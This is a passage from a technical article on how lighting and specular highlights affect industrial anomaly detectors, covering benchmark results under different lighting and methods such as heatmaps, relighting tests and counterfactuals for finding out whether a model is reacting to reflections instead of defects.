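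AU-PRO does not depend on a single threshold, and PatchCore looks much better by that measure. *Reproducing INP-Former* quotes results from the journal version of the dataset paper, which uses the strict 5% limit on false positives. With 512 × 512 pixel images under regular lighting, PatchCore scored 41.9% and EfficientAD 40.0%, so a factory that compared them only under its usual lighting would have had little reason to prefer either. Under mixed lighting, PatchCore fell to 35.8% and EfficientAD to about 25%.

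These comparisons probably understate the effect of unfamiliar light, because the mixed set draws each image's lighting at random from all the conditions, including the regular one. If a fifth of the mixed images had regular lighting and the score behaved like an average over images, PatchCore's fall of 6.1 points would mean a fall of 7.6 points on the rest.

### Exposure, extra lamps and different products

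The hidden sets do not show which change in lighting lowered performance. *Reproducing INP-Former* tests each lighting condition separately on the public test images. INP-Former is an anomaly detector that summarises each test image in a few vectors, called prototypes, which represent the image's dominant patterns. It then rebuilds the image's features from the prototypes and gives a high anomaly score to regions it rebuilds poorly. The researchers trained one version with a single prototype and another with the default six.

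Each product has 15 defective and 4 to 12 good images per condition, and the same scenes recur under the different lights. This table shows the average change from regular lighting, in percentage points:

| Condition | Products | AUROC, one prototype | AUROC, six prototypes | AU-PRO, one prototype | AU-PRO, six prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposed | 8 | +0.7 | +1.1 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
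| Underexposed | 8 | −2.6 | −4.0 | −3.1 | −4.7 |
| Shift 1 | 8 | −5.1 | −1.7 | −4.3 | −9.3 |
| Shift 2 | 7 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.5 | −3.4 |
| Shift 3 | 7 | −6.7 | −2.5 | −1.4 | −5.9 |
| Shift 4 | 1 | +6.7 | +12.0 | −8.9 | −13.2 |

Overexposure barely changed the scores, while underexposure lowered all four. The numbered shifts are harder to interpret because the same name can mean different lighting changes for different products. "Shift 1" may involve one lamp for walnuts and another for sheet metal, so an average over both does not describe a single physical change.

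The averages also hide large differences between products. These are the AU-PRO scores of the one-prototype version, in per cent:

| Product | Regular | Overexposed | Underexposed | Shift 1 | Shift 2 | Shift 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cans | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 5.6 | 0.8 | 4.3 |
| Fabric | 17.6 | 17.4 | 18.0 | 18.1 | 30.5 | 28.0 |
| Fruit jelly | 43.3 | 47.0 | 31.1 | 37.7 | – | – |
| Rice | 46.6 | 44.7 | 46.8 | 46.0 | 44.7 | 48.3 |
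| Sheet metal | 16.1 | 16.0 | 16.2 | 12.2 | 11.7 | 12.3 |
| Vials | 70.8 | 66.5 | 59.6 | 65.0 | 70.3 | 67.2 |
| Wall plugs | 20.2 | 19.8 | 20.2 | 23.5 | 17.7 | 24.1 |
| Walnuts | 60.1 | 60.3 | 59.0 | 33.2 | 59.7 | 37.8 |

Nearly all of the drop from underexposure came from fruit jelly and vials, where performance fell by 12 and 11 points. The other six products changed by about a point or less. The six-prototype version showed the same pattern, with losses of 16 and 19 points on these two products. Both let light through, and their darker areas may have had little brightness to lose, but the study did not test this explanation.

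Walnuts account for most of the fall in average AU-PRO under shift 1, which would have been only about one point without them. Their AU-PRO fell by 27 points, and their AUROC fell from 92.7% to 55.3%, which is close to chance. Walnuts are mostly matte, so the new light may well have changed their shadows more than their highlights. The largest fall under shift 1 therefore gives little information about glare.

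Sheet metal is more relevant to reflections. Overexposure and underexposure changed its AU-PRO by 0.2 points at most, but each of the three numbered shifts lowered it by about a quarter for the one-prototype version and about a third for the six-prototype version, from 9.8% to between 6.2% and 6.9%. These results fit the expectation that, on a smooth surface, a lamp's position affects the image more than its brightness does. But AUROC on sheet metal moved in opposite directions for the two versions, falling from 73% to between 53% and 60% with one prototype and rising from 42% to between 57% and 65% with six.

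Such contradictions are unsurprising with so few images. Sheet metal has only four good images per condition, so each one is in a quarter of the comparisons behind the AUROC. Vials have five good and 15 defective images, which make 75 pairs. On underexposed vials, the one-prototype version ranked 71 pairs correctly and the six-prototype version only 39. A single good vial that outscored every defective one would put 15 pairs in the wrong order and lower the AUROC by 20 percentage points. The researchers also trained each version only once, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

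Curved metal cans would be a good test of how highlights affect the detector, but it had already failed on them under regular lighting. With one prototype, its AUROC on the cans was 51%, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing, so it had little room to fall when the lighting changed.

INP-Former may also be unusually tolerant of changes in overall brightness, because it takes its prototypes from the test image itself. A change that affects the whole image changes the prototypes too, so the detector may still reconstruct the good regions well. A highlight that covers 1% of the surface would have much less influence on the prototypes, so it could still stand out from them as a scratch does.

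### Ten lightings, all of them in the training set

Cao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay*, varied the light and the viewpoint together. Their dataset, M2AD, covers 999 specimens in ten categories, made of materials such as clay, plastic, wood, fabric and metal. A turntable rotated each specimen in 30° steps to give 12 views, and four bar lamps and a ring lamp lit each view in ten combinations. This produced 120 images per specimen and 119,880 in total.

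Many defects were hard to detect in some of these images. To choose images for a test on single pictures, Cao and colleagues trained networks on labelled defects and compared the networks' predictions with the annotators' outlines. They kept an image only if the network's confidence was at least 50% and the area shared by the predicted and annotated outlines was at least 30% of the area they covered together. On average, about 75% of the images of defective specimens passed.

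A person might have seen the defect in some of the other 25%, where the networks missed it. Both the view and the light changed, so the figure does not isolate the effect of either. But it suggests that one fixed camera and one fixed lamp would often give poor evidence of a defect that is present.

In the single-image test, Dinomaly, a detector that reconstructs image features, had the highest AUROC, at 81.3%, compared with 99.6% on MVTec AD. Its results ranged from 71.7% on dolls to 91.6% on teapots. RD++ reached 78.8%, CDO 72.2%, INP-Former 67.3% and MSFlow 60.5%.

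M2AD does not test performance under unfamiliar lighting, because its training images include all ten lighting combinations. Cao and colleagues suggest that the detectors cannot distinguish subtle defects from the wide variation in how good parts look. If so, training on more lighting conditions will not solve the problem by itself, although these results do not show how much worse the detectors would have done without the varied lighting.

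A second test averages the predictions from the ten lightings for each view of a specimen, which raises Dinomaly's AUROC only to 83.0%. The gain is hard to interpret because this test also includes the images that the first one discarded. Averaging over all 120 images of a specimen gives 90.0%.

When the number of images per specimen rose from 48 to 72, the AUROC of RD++ fell by 0.9 points. Adding lighting conditions while keeping the views fixed also brought diminishing returns. Cao and colleagues suggest that averaging may accumulate noise.

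Averaging defect scores over several lightings can rank a good part as more defective than a scratched one. In an invented example with ten lightings, a scratched part scores 0.9 under the two that reveal the scratch and 0.2 under the other eight, for an average of 0.34. A good part scores 0.7 under the three that produce a conspicuous highlight and 0.2 under the other seven, for an average of 0.35. Using the highest score instead would separate these two parts, but a highlight under any one of the ten lightings could then cause a good part to be rejected.

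### Harder datasets also lower the score

The scores of 99.6% and 81.3% come from different products with different defects, so the fall between them does not measure the effect of lighting alone. Some M2AD defects cover only about four pixels in images shrunk to 256 × 256. When Cao and colleagues doubled the width and height of Dinomaly's input images without changing the lighting, its AUROC for each view rose from 83.0% to 88.3%. Low resolution must therefore account for some of the errors.

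MVTec AD 2 allows a rough estimate of how much of the performance gap between datasets is due to lighting. With six prototypes, INP-Former has an AUROC of 99.7% on MVTec AD and 63.4% on the public images of MVTec AD 2, a gap of 36 points. Under regular lighting alone, its average on MVTec AD 2 is 68.2%. About 31 of the 36 points therefore remain when the lighting matches the training images, and most of the gap comes from harder products and defects.

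The same limitation applies to AeBAD, a dataset of aero-engine blades that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *Industrial anomaly detection with domain shift* (2023). Baitieva and colleagues list its still-image part as 2,159 real images of one type of product. PatchCore's AUROC is 99.1% on MVTec AD and 71.0% on the blades. The blades' test images differ from the training images in viewpoint as well as light, and blades are a different product from anything in MVTec AD, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole 28-point fall to lighting. The fall does show that good results on one benchmark may not carry over to another.

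### What AUROC and AU-PRO leave out

Even when the parts stay the same, a lower AUROC does not reveal which error became more common. Suppose three good parts score 1, 2 and 3, three defective parts score 4, 5 and 6, and the station rejects everything above 3.2. A new lamp could change the scores in several ways:

| Effect of the new lamp | AUROC | Good parts rejected | Defective parts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
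| No change | 100% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Good parts score 2.5 higher | 67% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Defective parts score 2.5 lower | 67% | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| All parts score 2.5 higher | 100% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Two lamps can lower the AUROC by the same amount even though one causes only false rejects and the other only missed defects. In the last row, the AUROC stays perfect while the station rejects every part. The comparison of lighting conditions above has the same limitation, because *Reproducing INP-Former* calculates the AUROC within each condition. If a lamp raised all the anomaly scores equally, the AUROC would not change.

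The public images of walnuts suggest that scores drift in this way. The one-prototype version's AUROC averages 80.2% when each of the six lighting conditions is evaluated separately, but it is 75.5% when the images from all six are ranked together. For the six-prototype version, the figures are 84.2% and 77.5%. Each condition contributes the same number of images, so the lower combined result probably means that good walnuts under one light can score higher than defective walnuts under another. A single threshold for all six conditions would then work badly.

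AU-PRO has a similar weakness because it can fall for two different reasons. It falls when the detector gives a highlight on sound metal a higher anomaly score than a scratch, because any threshold low enough to flag the scratch also flags the highlight. It also falls when the scratch becomes fainter and the background stays the same. The drop on sheet metal could have either cause or both.

The lighting changes tested may also be the wrong kind. Changing the exposure leaves the highlights where they are, whereas moving the lamp shifts them, so a detector could handle exposure changes well and fail when the lamp moves.

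The problem is worse when researchers alter the light in software. To simulate changing conditions, Baitieva and colleagues multiplied the brightness of their test images by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 and added artificial shadows. They altered sharpness, noise and camera position in the same experiment, and applied one or two randomly chosen changes to each image. Changing brightness in software also cannot recover detail inside a highlight. If a highlight has a uniform grey level of 255, halving its brightness produces a uniform patch at about 128, whereas a shorter exposure in a real camera might have revealed a scratch there.

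The annual challenge that Heckler-Kram and colleagues describe also used artificial changes in 2024 and switched to real lighting changes in 2025. They warn that ageing lamps and stray light can cause false rejects on production lines, but the challenge ranks detectors by pixel F1 and does not count rejected parts.

### A measurement that would isolate highlights

To isolate the effect of highlights, researchers could keep the camera and a clean, undamaged part still and move only the lamp, so that the highlight moves across the surface. They could use a small matte patch beside the part to adjust the exposure until the overall brightness matched the original set-up. They would test a detector trained under the original lighting, without changing its threshold.

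Photographing good parts with the lamp in different positions would show what share the detector rejects at each position and how often the highest anomaly score falls on the highlight. A second series, with the lamp in its original position but brighter or dimmer, would show how many rejections come from brightness alone. Photographing defective parts in the same way would show how many defects the detector misses at each lamp position.

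Cao and colleagues and *Reproducing INP-Former* do not report these figures, but a researcher could do much of the work of measuring them with M2AD's images. Each good specimen appears in the same position under ten lightings, so the researcher could train a detector on images from some lightings and count false rejects under the others. They would still need to match the brightness of the images, because the lightings use different combinations of lamps.

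The public part of MVTec AD 2 has too few good images for such a count. With 12 good images per condition, a single false reject gives a rate of 8%, and with four it gives 25%. If a new lamp raised the true rate from 1% to 5%, a test with 12 good images would produce no false rejects 54% of the time. With 300 good parts, the expected number of false rejects would rise from 3 to 15, an increase unlikely to be due to chance.

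## Testing whether a model is reacting to reflections

When a station rejects a defect-free chrome handle with a bright streak, an engineer can use an attribution map, a heatmap that estimates how much each image region contributed to the model's output. These maps are easy to produce, but the evidence that they can expose a shortcut is mixed. The engineer can also alter the streak, by changing the light or editing the image, and see whether the model still rejects the handle. These tests take more work but give stronger evidence.

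### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Grad-CAM is a common method for classifiers. The late layers of such a network produce a stack of feature maps, coarse grids that each record where one feature occurs. Grad-CAM calculates how much the defect score would rise if the values in a feature map rose slightly, and averages this slope over the grid to get the map's weight. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

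weight of map k = average over the grid of ∂(defect score)/∂(value in map k)

heatmap = max(0, sum over k of weight of map k × map k)

Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image and rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. In an invented example with two feature maps, one responds to bright lines and has a weight of 0.6, and the other responds to rough texture and has a weight of −0.2:

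| Position | Line feature | Texture feature | Weighted sum | Heatmap value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight | 5.0 | 1.0 | 2.80 | 1.00 |
| Faint scratch | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Plain metal | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.08 | 0 |

A heatmap that peaks on a highlight shows that the features that raise the defect score are strongest near it, but it does not prove that the part would have passed without the highlight. Many networks reduce a 224-pixel image to a 7 × 7 grid of cells that each cover 32 × 32 pixels, so a scratch ten pixels from the highlight can fall in the same cell. Rescaling the heatmap gives the strongest region a value of 1 even when the network gives the part a very low defect score. The highlight may also be caused by a real dent.

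A heatmap centred on a real defect can also mislead. The pixel-level maps that Kauffmann and colleagues made for D2Neighbors mostly highlighted the defects, and only a further breakdown by spatial frequency showed how much the detector relied on fine noise.

PatchCore doesn't need Grad-CAM because its score comes directly from its map of distances. The map shows an engineer which patch caused the rejection, but not whether the patch was unusual because of its brightness, its sharp edge or a scratch inside it.

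### Do heatmaps reveal shortcuts?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, deliberately trained networks to rely on shortcuts. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They then added the same signal to new images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the signal if more than 85% of these images switched to the class trained with it. Networks with a switch rate below 10% for every signal served as the normal comparison.

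The study tested four gradient-based heatmap methods, not including Grad-CAM, and compared maps using a similarity measure on which 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. For hand X-rays with a tag, maps from networks that relied on the tag had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that marks only the tag. But maps from normal networks, which ignored the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61. A heatmap can therefore mark a conspicuous object that has little effect on the output, and highlights on chrome are very conspicuous. None of the methods reliably revealed when a network relied on the blur.

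In one study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. For a classifier that relied on a spurious signal, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with heatmaps, whether or not participants knew that such signals were possible. It fell to 2 only when participants knew this and saw results from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a network's output depends on a concept chosen by the user.

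Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues disputed the measurements in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022). In their set-up, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the first of these similarity measures, and ideal heatmaps scored 1.000. Adebayo and colleagues had found a similarity near zero between two random images, so the result probably depends on how the software prepares the maps. The result still makes a similarity of 0.65 hard to interpret on its own.

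Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human judge with a classifier. For each of three artefacts (a small square, a stripe and noise), they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then tested it on single explanations from the other 30 of each kind. With heatmaps, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of simple shapes and 99% to 100% on another, compared with 50% for guessing. On the second set, it succeeded even with images that lacked the artefact and belonged to classes unrelated to it, where a person would see nothing suspicious in the heatmap.

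The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because heatmaps can contain information about a shortcut that people cannot see. The judge had also learned from 140 networks trained with or without the artefact it was looking for, help that a factory would not have. An engineer who suspects highlights knows what to look for, as in the easier condition of the study by Adebayo and colleagues, but that study's false alarms on the tag remain a problem.

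### An audit of inspection networks

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested heatmaps on wafer maps, which are small diagrams of the working and faulty chips on a silicon wafer. They trained each of four kinds of network three times on about 173,000 labelled maps in nine classes.

A ResNet18 with added attention modules and a DenseNet121 both classified wafer defects with a balanced accuracy of about 90%, but their Grad-CAM heatmaps were almost uncorrelated with the faulty chips (rank correlations of 0.04 and 0.02, respectively). The ResNet18 heatmap was nearly the same for every wafer, with a blob in the upper left corner. The DenseNet121 blobs were also largely fixed, in a lower corner for most classes.

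Jia and colleagues used RISE to show that the networks did depend on particular pixels. RISE hides random parts of the image, 4,000 times in this case, and records how the output changes. To compare heatmaps, they deleted pixels in order of importance and tracked the probability of the predicted class. The area under the resulting curve is small if the heatmap ranks the influential pixels first. For the ResNet, it was 0.49 with Grad-CAM and 0.09 with RISE, so the fault lay in Grad-CAM.

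Wafer maps have no reflections, and at 64 × 64 pixels they are much smaller than most inspection photographs. A standard ResNet18 would reduce such an image to a 2 × 2 grid, so a heatmap could narrow a feature's location only to a quarter of the wafer. That may explain why the blobs are coarse, but not why they stay in the same corner.

The result also did not carry over to photographs. On 200 defective images from MVTec AD, Grad-CAM did better than RISE for the same kind of ResNet, with areas of 0.41 and 0.89 respectively. The heatmaps for ViT-Tiny, a network that exchanges information between image patches, overlapped the real defects best, but its heatmap method had the worst deletion result of the four. A heatmap that matches the defect outline can therefore be a poor guide to what drives the network's output. Jia and colleagues trained each network only once on these photographs and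 call this part exploratory.

Before interpreting a heatmap that peaks on a highlight, an engineer should compare it with the maps for twenty other handles, including some without highlights. If the peak is always in the same place, it is not evidence that the model is reacting to the highlight.

Heatmaps may still help the people who re-check parts. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that inspection workers randomly assigned to see a quality score with a heatmap performed better than those who saw only the score. But their task was to judge products, and a worker can follow a heatmap to a bright streak, examine the metal there and accept the part without knowing why the network flagged it.

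### Moving the lamp

In a relighting test, engineers move the reflections by photographing the same defect-free part under several lamp positions. They check whether the region the model flags moves with the highlight or stays in the same place on the metal, as a scratch would.

A relighting test varies the light while the part stays still. *A Structured Benchmark for Text-Guided Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a mount that would keep the part still, in which three pins fix the position and rotation of an electronics panel under a single camera. The study itself keeps the light constant so that differences between images come from the panels.

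The lamp has to move far enough for the highlight's shift to show in the model's output. By the earlier formula, moving the lamp 10° shifts a highlight on a cylinder of 20 mm radius by 1.7 mm. If the image covers 56 mm and PatchCore divides it into 28 × 28 patches, each patch is 2 mm wide, so the shift may not show. Moving the lamp 30° shifts the highlight by 5.2 mm, or between two and three patches. A flagged region that moves by about 5 mm is following the reflection, and one that stays in place is probably a mark on the metal.

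If the flag disappears when the lamp is moved, either the highlight has left the part or a real scratch no longer catches the light. Testing more lamp positions usually shows which.

To measure how often this happens, suppose engineers photograph 200 handles, all confirmed as good, under the normal lamp and again under the moved one. They leave the network and its threshold unchanged. The system flags 4 handles under the normal lamp and 38 under the moved one, including 3 handles that it flags both times:

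| | Flagged, moved lamp | Passed, moved lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, normal lamp | 3 | 1 |
| Passed, normal lamp | 35 | 161 |

McNemar's test uses only the 36 handles whose result changed. If the lamp position made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 35 to 1 is

p = 2 × (1 + 36)/2³⁶ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁹

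or about one in a billion. With a split of 5 to 1, p would be 0.22, and the engineers would need more parts. The size of the effect matters too. The false-reject rate rose from 2% to 19%, and the 95% confidence interval for this increase runs from roughly 12 to 22 percentage points. The calculation assumes 200 separate handles, so ten photographs each of 20 handles would not do.

The p-value shows that moving the lamp changed the decisions, but not that highlights were responsible. Moving the lamp may also have darkened the whole image, which the brightness control described earlier would reveal. It also helps to count how many flagged regions fall on highlights, as suggested earlier for published test images. If highlights cover 5% of the surface but contain 31 of the 38 flagged regions, that would be strong evidence that the model is reacting to them.

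A network can depend heavily on highlights and still pass McNemar's test. Suppose a classifier treats every highlight as a defect and flags 90 handles under each of two lamp positions, 80 of them the same. Ten handles are flagged only under the first position and ten only under the second, so p is 1. The flagged regions would still move with the lamp, so engineers need to record where the flags are as well as how many there are. Adding a lamp position that puts no highlight on the handle would also reveal the dependence, because the classifier's false rejects should nearly disappear there.

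In the first example, 196 of the 200 handles passed under the normal lamp, although their chrome had highlights under that lamp too. This suggests that the model is reacting to unfamiliar highlights rather than treating all highlights as defects. The three handles flagged under both lamps are worth inspecting again, since they may have real defects that the inspectors missed.

These numbers are invented, but the M2AD images could supply real ones, because Cao and colleagues deliberately left highlights and underexposed areas in them.

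### A dent whose highlight moves

A real dent can be mistaken for a harmless reflection because the highlight in it also moves when the lamp moves, but that highlight stays inside the dent.

The shallow dent in the earlier example is 4 mm across and 0.01 mm deep. If its profile is parabolic, it acts as a concave mirror with a radius of curvature of 200 mm. Suppose the dent is in a flat plate under a small lamp 500 mm away. Moving the lamp by 1°, or about 9 mm, moves the highlight by 1.7 mm. A highlight that starts in the centre of the dent reaches the rim after about 1.1° and then disappears, whereas on an undamaged surface with the same radius it would keep moving. Engineers should therefore move the lamp in small steps, because a single move of 30° would make the dent's highlight vanish and look as if it had been a harmless reflection.

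The direction in which the highlight moves is another clue. When the lamp moves, a highlight on a convex surface moves towards the lamp's new position, while one in a hollow moves the opposite way. On a car panel with a radius of curvature of 2 m, moving the lamp by 1° shifts the normal highlight 17 mm towards the lamp's new position and the highlight in the dent about 2 mm away from it.

This clue fails on tightly curved parts. The same dent in a handle with a radius of 20 mm flattens the surface only slightly, to a radius of about 22 mm. The highlight in the dent still moves in the usual direction, by 1.9 mm instead of 1.7 mm when the lamp moves by 10°. A camera may not resolve the difference.

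Overlaying the regions flagged at every lamp position is more reliable than checking only whether a flag moves. The flagged regions stay within a small area around a dent but form a trail across a sound surface. Because flags around dents also move, software that dismisses every moving flag would miss dents, so the test should measure how far the flag travels and where it stops.

### Adding, moving and painting out highlights

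Engineers can also edit the highlight in an existing image and run the network again without access to the part. For example, they can paste a highlight into images of good parts that the network passed and measure what share it now rejects. Adebayo and colleagues used the same method with hospital tags.

The rejection rate for images with pasted highlights means little without a control, because the network may be reacting to the seams of the edit. One control is to paste a dull patch of the same shape and size into the same images. If the network rejects just as many of these, most of the effect comes from pasting. Moving a highlight from its usual place to an unusual one tests whether the network reacts to unfamiliar positions, but the pasted highlight often looks wrong there because its width should change with the curvature of the surface.

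Painting out a highlight tests whether the model rejected the part because of it. Software can find highlights by looking for high brightness with nearly equal red, green and blue values, a rule that *Disparity Estimation of Planar Reflective Surfaces Using Specular Reflections* (2026) describes for white or near-white highlights. White paint can satisfy the same rule. *UnReflectAnything* (2025) reports that its highlight-removal network mistook white tissue in medical images and bright sky for reflections and painted over them. At an inspection station, the same mistake could erase a white stain, and a good score after the edit would wrongly suggest that the stain was glare.

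The choice of filling matters as well. A black patch on metal with a grey level of 100 creates a step of 100 levels at its border, about two-thirds as large as the edge of the saturated highlight that it replaced. In the wafer study, Jia and colleagues repeated their deletion test with blurred pixels instead of zeros. Lower values mean that the heatmap ranked the influential pixels better:

| Network and heatmap | Filled with zeros | Filled with blur |
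|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| ResNet18 with attention, Grad-CAM | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.54 | 0.68 |

The best method in the first column is close to the worst in the second, although both columns use the same networks and heatmaps. Filling with zeros suits wafer maps, where zero means background, and filling with blur can leave part of a defect visible. Neither filling is obviously right for chrome.

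If the engineers have already photographed the part once under each of two lamps, they can replace the highlight with the same area from the second image, adjusted to match the brightness of the first. The patch then shows the actual metal, including any scratch the highlight had hidden. As a control, they should make an edit of the same size elsewhere on the part. If the anomaly score falls from 0.50 to 0.15 when they replace the highlight but stays at 0.50 after the control edit, the highlight caused the high score in that image.

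### Generated counterfactuals

In the edits above, a person decides what to change. A counterfactual method searches for a change that lowers the anomaly score. Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Anomalies*, define a counterfactual for an anomalous image x as a modified image x′ for which

anomaly score of x′ ≈ 0 and total pixel difference between x and x′ ≤ ε

where ε is a small limit. They train a generator network to produce such images. Its training penalises high anomaly scores, unrealistic images and unnecessary changes, and a further penalty pushes the generator to offer several distinct alternatives for each anomaly.

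In one experiment, normal images contained either a red digit or the digit one in any colour. For an anomaly such as a seven that wasn't red, one counterfactual turned the digit into a one and another turned it red. An existing heatmap method marked only the strokes that differ from a one and didn't show that colour mattered. In another experiment, ships were the normal class, and the counterfactuals for two of the three detectors often changed the background while leaving the original object recognisable, which showed that those detectors were relying largely on the background.

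A heatmap cannot clearly show the influence of colour, background or the sharpness of a highlight's edge. For a rejected handle, one counterfactual might dim the highlight and another might soften its edges. If softening alone lowers the score, an engineer can look for a change in the lamp that made the reflections sharper.

It is uncertain whether this would work on industrial images. On MVTec AD, the generator turned defective products into healthy-looking ones, but Liznerski and colleagues write that these images "do not provide valuable insight", because it is already fairly clear why a detector flags a visible defect. The explanation might be more useful for a false reject with no visible defect.

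The generator can also fail to produce images that score as normal. If its images scored like real normal ones, the AUROC between the two sets would be about 50%. It was 48% to 55% for photographs of everyday objects when one class was treated as normal, but 72% to 81% for handwritten digits, so many of the altered digits still had raised scores. A successful counterfactual shows one change that would have been enough to make the score normal, but other changes might also have worked. Removing a streak may lower the score whether the streak was glare or a scratch.

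### Models that output named concepts

A concept bottleneck model converts the image into scores for named properties, such as "hole" or "uneven tone", and then calculates the verdict from those scores alone. If "highlight" is one of the properties, an engineer can see how its score affects the verdict and can correct it.

Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models*, built such a system for industrial images. A vision-language model described 5% of the images and extracted up to five concepts from each description. It merged similar concepts, leaving fewer than fifty, and labelled every image with the ones it found. A small network then learned to predict the concepts and the verdict together. To correct a concept, the user sets its score to a typical high or low value from training, and the model recalculates the verdict.

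Unlike most anomaly detectors, this system needs defective examples. These are its average results on MVTec AD:

| Defective images used in training | AUROC, verdict | AUROC, concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the real ones | 97% | 86% |
| One real image per defect type | 77% | 68% |
| One per type plus synthetic ones | 85% | 72% |
| Synthetic ones only | 77% | 73% |

The concept scores for metal nuts, one of the shinier products, had an AUROC of 92% with most of the real defects. With only synthetic defects, the AUROC was 59%, so the named concepts explain little in that case.

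A factory could add "highlight" to the model's concepts and set it to "absent" for a good handle that the model rejected. If the handle now passes, the verdict depended on that concept. But the highlight may also have raised the score for "surface discontinuity", in which case the handle would still fail, for a plausible but wrong reason. Stropeni and colleagues checked their automatic labels against manual ones. Labels for highlights would need the same check, because vision-language models, too, can confuse highlights with scratches.

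### Error rates by lighting, pose and curvature

Factories can learn a good deal from images they already have by splitting the errors into groups. The classifier in the earlier example, which learned that highlights mean defects, was correct on 92.6% of test images. Splitting the 2,000 images by highlight shows where it fails:

| Group | Images | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, no highlight | 900 | 18 rejected | 2% |
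| Good, highlight | 100 | 100 rejected | 100% |
| Defective, highlight | 900 | 0 passed | 0% |
| Defective, no highlight | 100 | 30 passed | 30% |

The two groups with high error rates contain only a tenth of the images, so their errors have little effect on the overall accuracy. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) likewise explains that when most of the data contain the shortcut, the groups without it are small, which makes evaluation unreliable.

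The pattern of errors can help identify the cause. A model that uses highlights as a shortcut for detecting defects rejects good parts with highlights and misses defects on parts without them. An anomaly detector that reacts to unfamiliar highlights also rejects good parts, but it should not be especially prone to missing defects on parts without highlights. If the images are ambiguous, false rejects and missed defects should both be common among parts with thin bright lines, because the images don't contain enough information to distinguish defects from reflections.

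Comparing false-reject rates by one property at a time can mislead. Suppose the rate is 0.5% for handles held in fixture A and 3.5% in fixture B, which tilts them slightly, and replacing the lamp changes neither rate. If fixture B holds 20% of the handles under the old lamp and 80% under the new one, the overall rate rises from 1.1% to 2.9%. The new lamp appears to have caused the rise, but the cause is the larger share of tilted handles. Comparing the lamps within each fixture avoids this error.

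The groups also have to be large enough. If a model rejects none of 100 good parts, its true false-reject rate could still be as high as about 3%. Three lamps, four poses and three levels of curvature make 36 groups, so testing 300 good parts in each would require 10,800 photographs.

To test the effect of curvature, engineers can compare areas of surface rather than whole parts, since one handle has both flat faces and tight edges. They can take the curvature at each point from the part's design file and count false alarms per square centimetre at each level of curvature. A higher rate on tight edges would be consistent with the model reacting to reflections, but burrs and badly cropped borders also occur at edges, so engineers would need a relighting test to confirm the cause.

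Clustering can suggest a property to split by when nobody knows which one to use. Software groups flagged patches from false rejects that have similar features, and an engineer looks at examples from each group. One group might contain narrow streaks, another dust, and a third the printed edge of a label.

Plotting the positions and times of flags can also help identify their cause. Flags that stay in the same place in the image while cylindrical parts rotate could come from a highlight or from dirt on the lens, and wiping the lens distinguishes the two. If a group of false rejects begins on the day of a lamp change, the lamp may be the cause. Clustering finds only what the rejected parts have in common. The same streaks may be just as frequent on parts that passed, so engineers have to check a sample of those before concluding that the streaks caused the rejections.

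### What each test can separate

A useful test has to distinguish a learned shortcut from an unfamiliar highlight, and both from an ambiguous image. The costs below are rough estimates:

| Test | What it can separate | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | none of the causes; it shows where to look | one extra calculation per image, or thousands for RISE |
| Relighting | a reflection from a surface mark, which resolves many ambiguous images; a shortcut from an unfamiliar highlight, if some lamp positions match the training images | a movable lamp and a fixed mount; 400 photographs at 30 seconds each take over three hours |
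| Editing | a shortcut from an unfamiliar highlight, by adding both usual and unusual highlights | software work and control edits, but no parts |
| Counterfactual images | none reliably; they suggest which property matters | training a generator and checking its images |
| Concept model | a shortcut, if correcting the highlight concept changes the verdict | defective examples, concept labels and a new model |
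| Errors by group | all three, from the pattern of false rejects and missed defects | many images with verified labels, including parts that passed |
| Clustering of false rejects | none by itself; it suggests groups to test | a second inspection of rejected parts |

Editing an image cannot show whether it is ambiguous, because a pasted reflection that exactly matches a scratch gets the same score as the scratch. A better check is to have experienced inspectors judge the part from the picture alone, then with the part in hand. If they can tell scratches from reflections only with the part in hand, the picture probably lacks the information, although a network might still find a cue that people overlook.

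False rejects on a single production line can also have several causes. A classifier may have learned a shortcut from badly collected images, and some scratches may look exactly like reflections. Removing the shortcut would then reduce false rejects but not eliminate them, and the engineers would have to repeat the relighting test on the parts the new model still rejects.

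## Changing the lighting and the camera to separate reflections from defects

When an image is ambiguous, engineers need to take a better one, because retraining the network cannot resolve the ambiguity. They can surround the part with even light, block the highlight before it reaches the sensor, or take several pictures under different lamps. Each method also changes which defects are visible. For example, removing every reflection from chrome hides its shallow dents.

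### Dome lighting

A dome lamp covers the part with an evenly lit white hemisphere, and the camera points down through a hole at the top. Wherever a polished surface reflects the camera's line of sight, that line ends on the dome, so

brightness = reflectance × dome brightness

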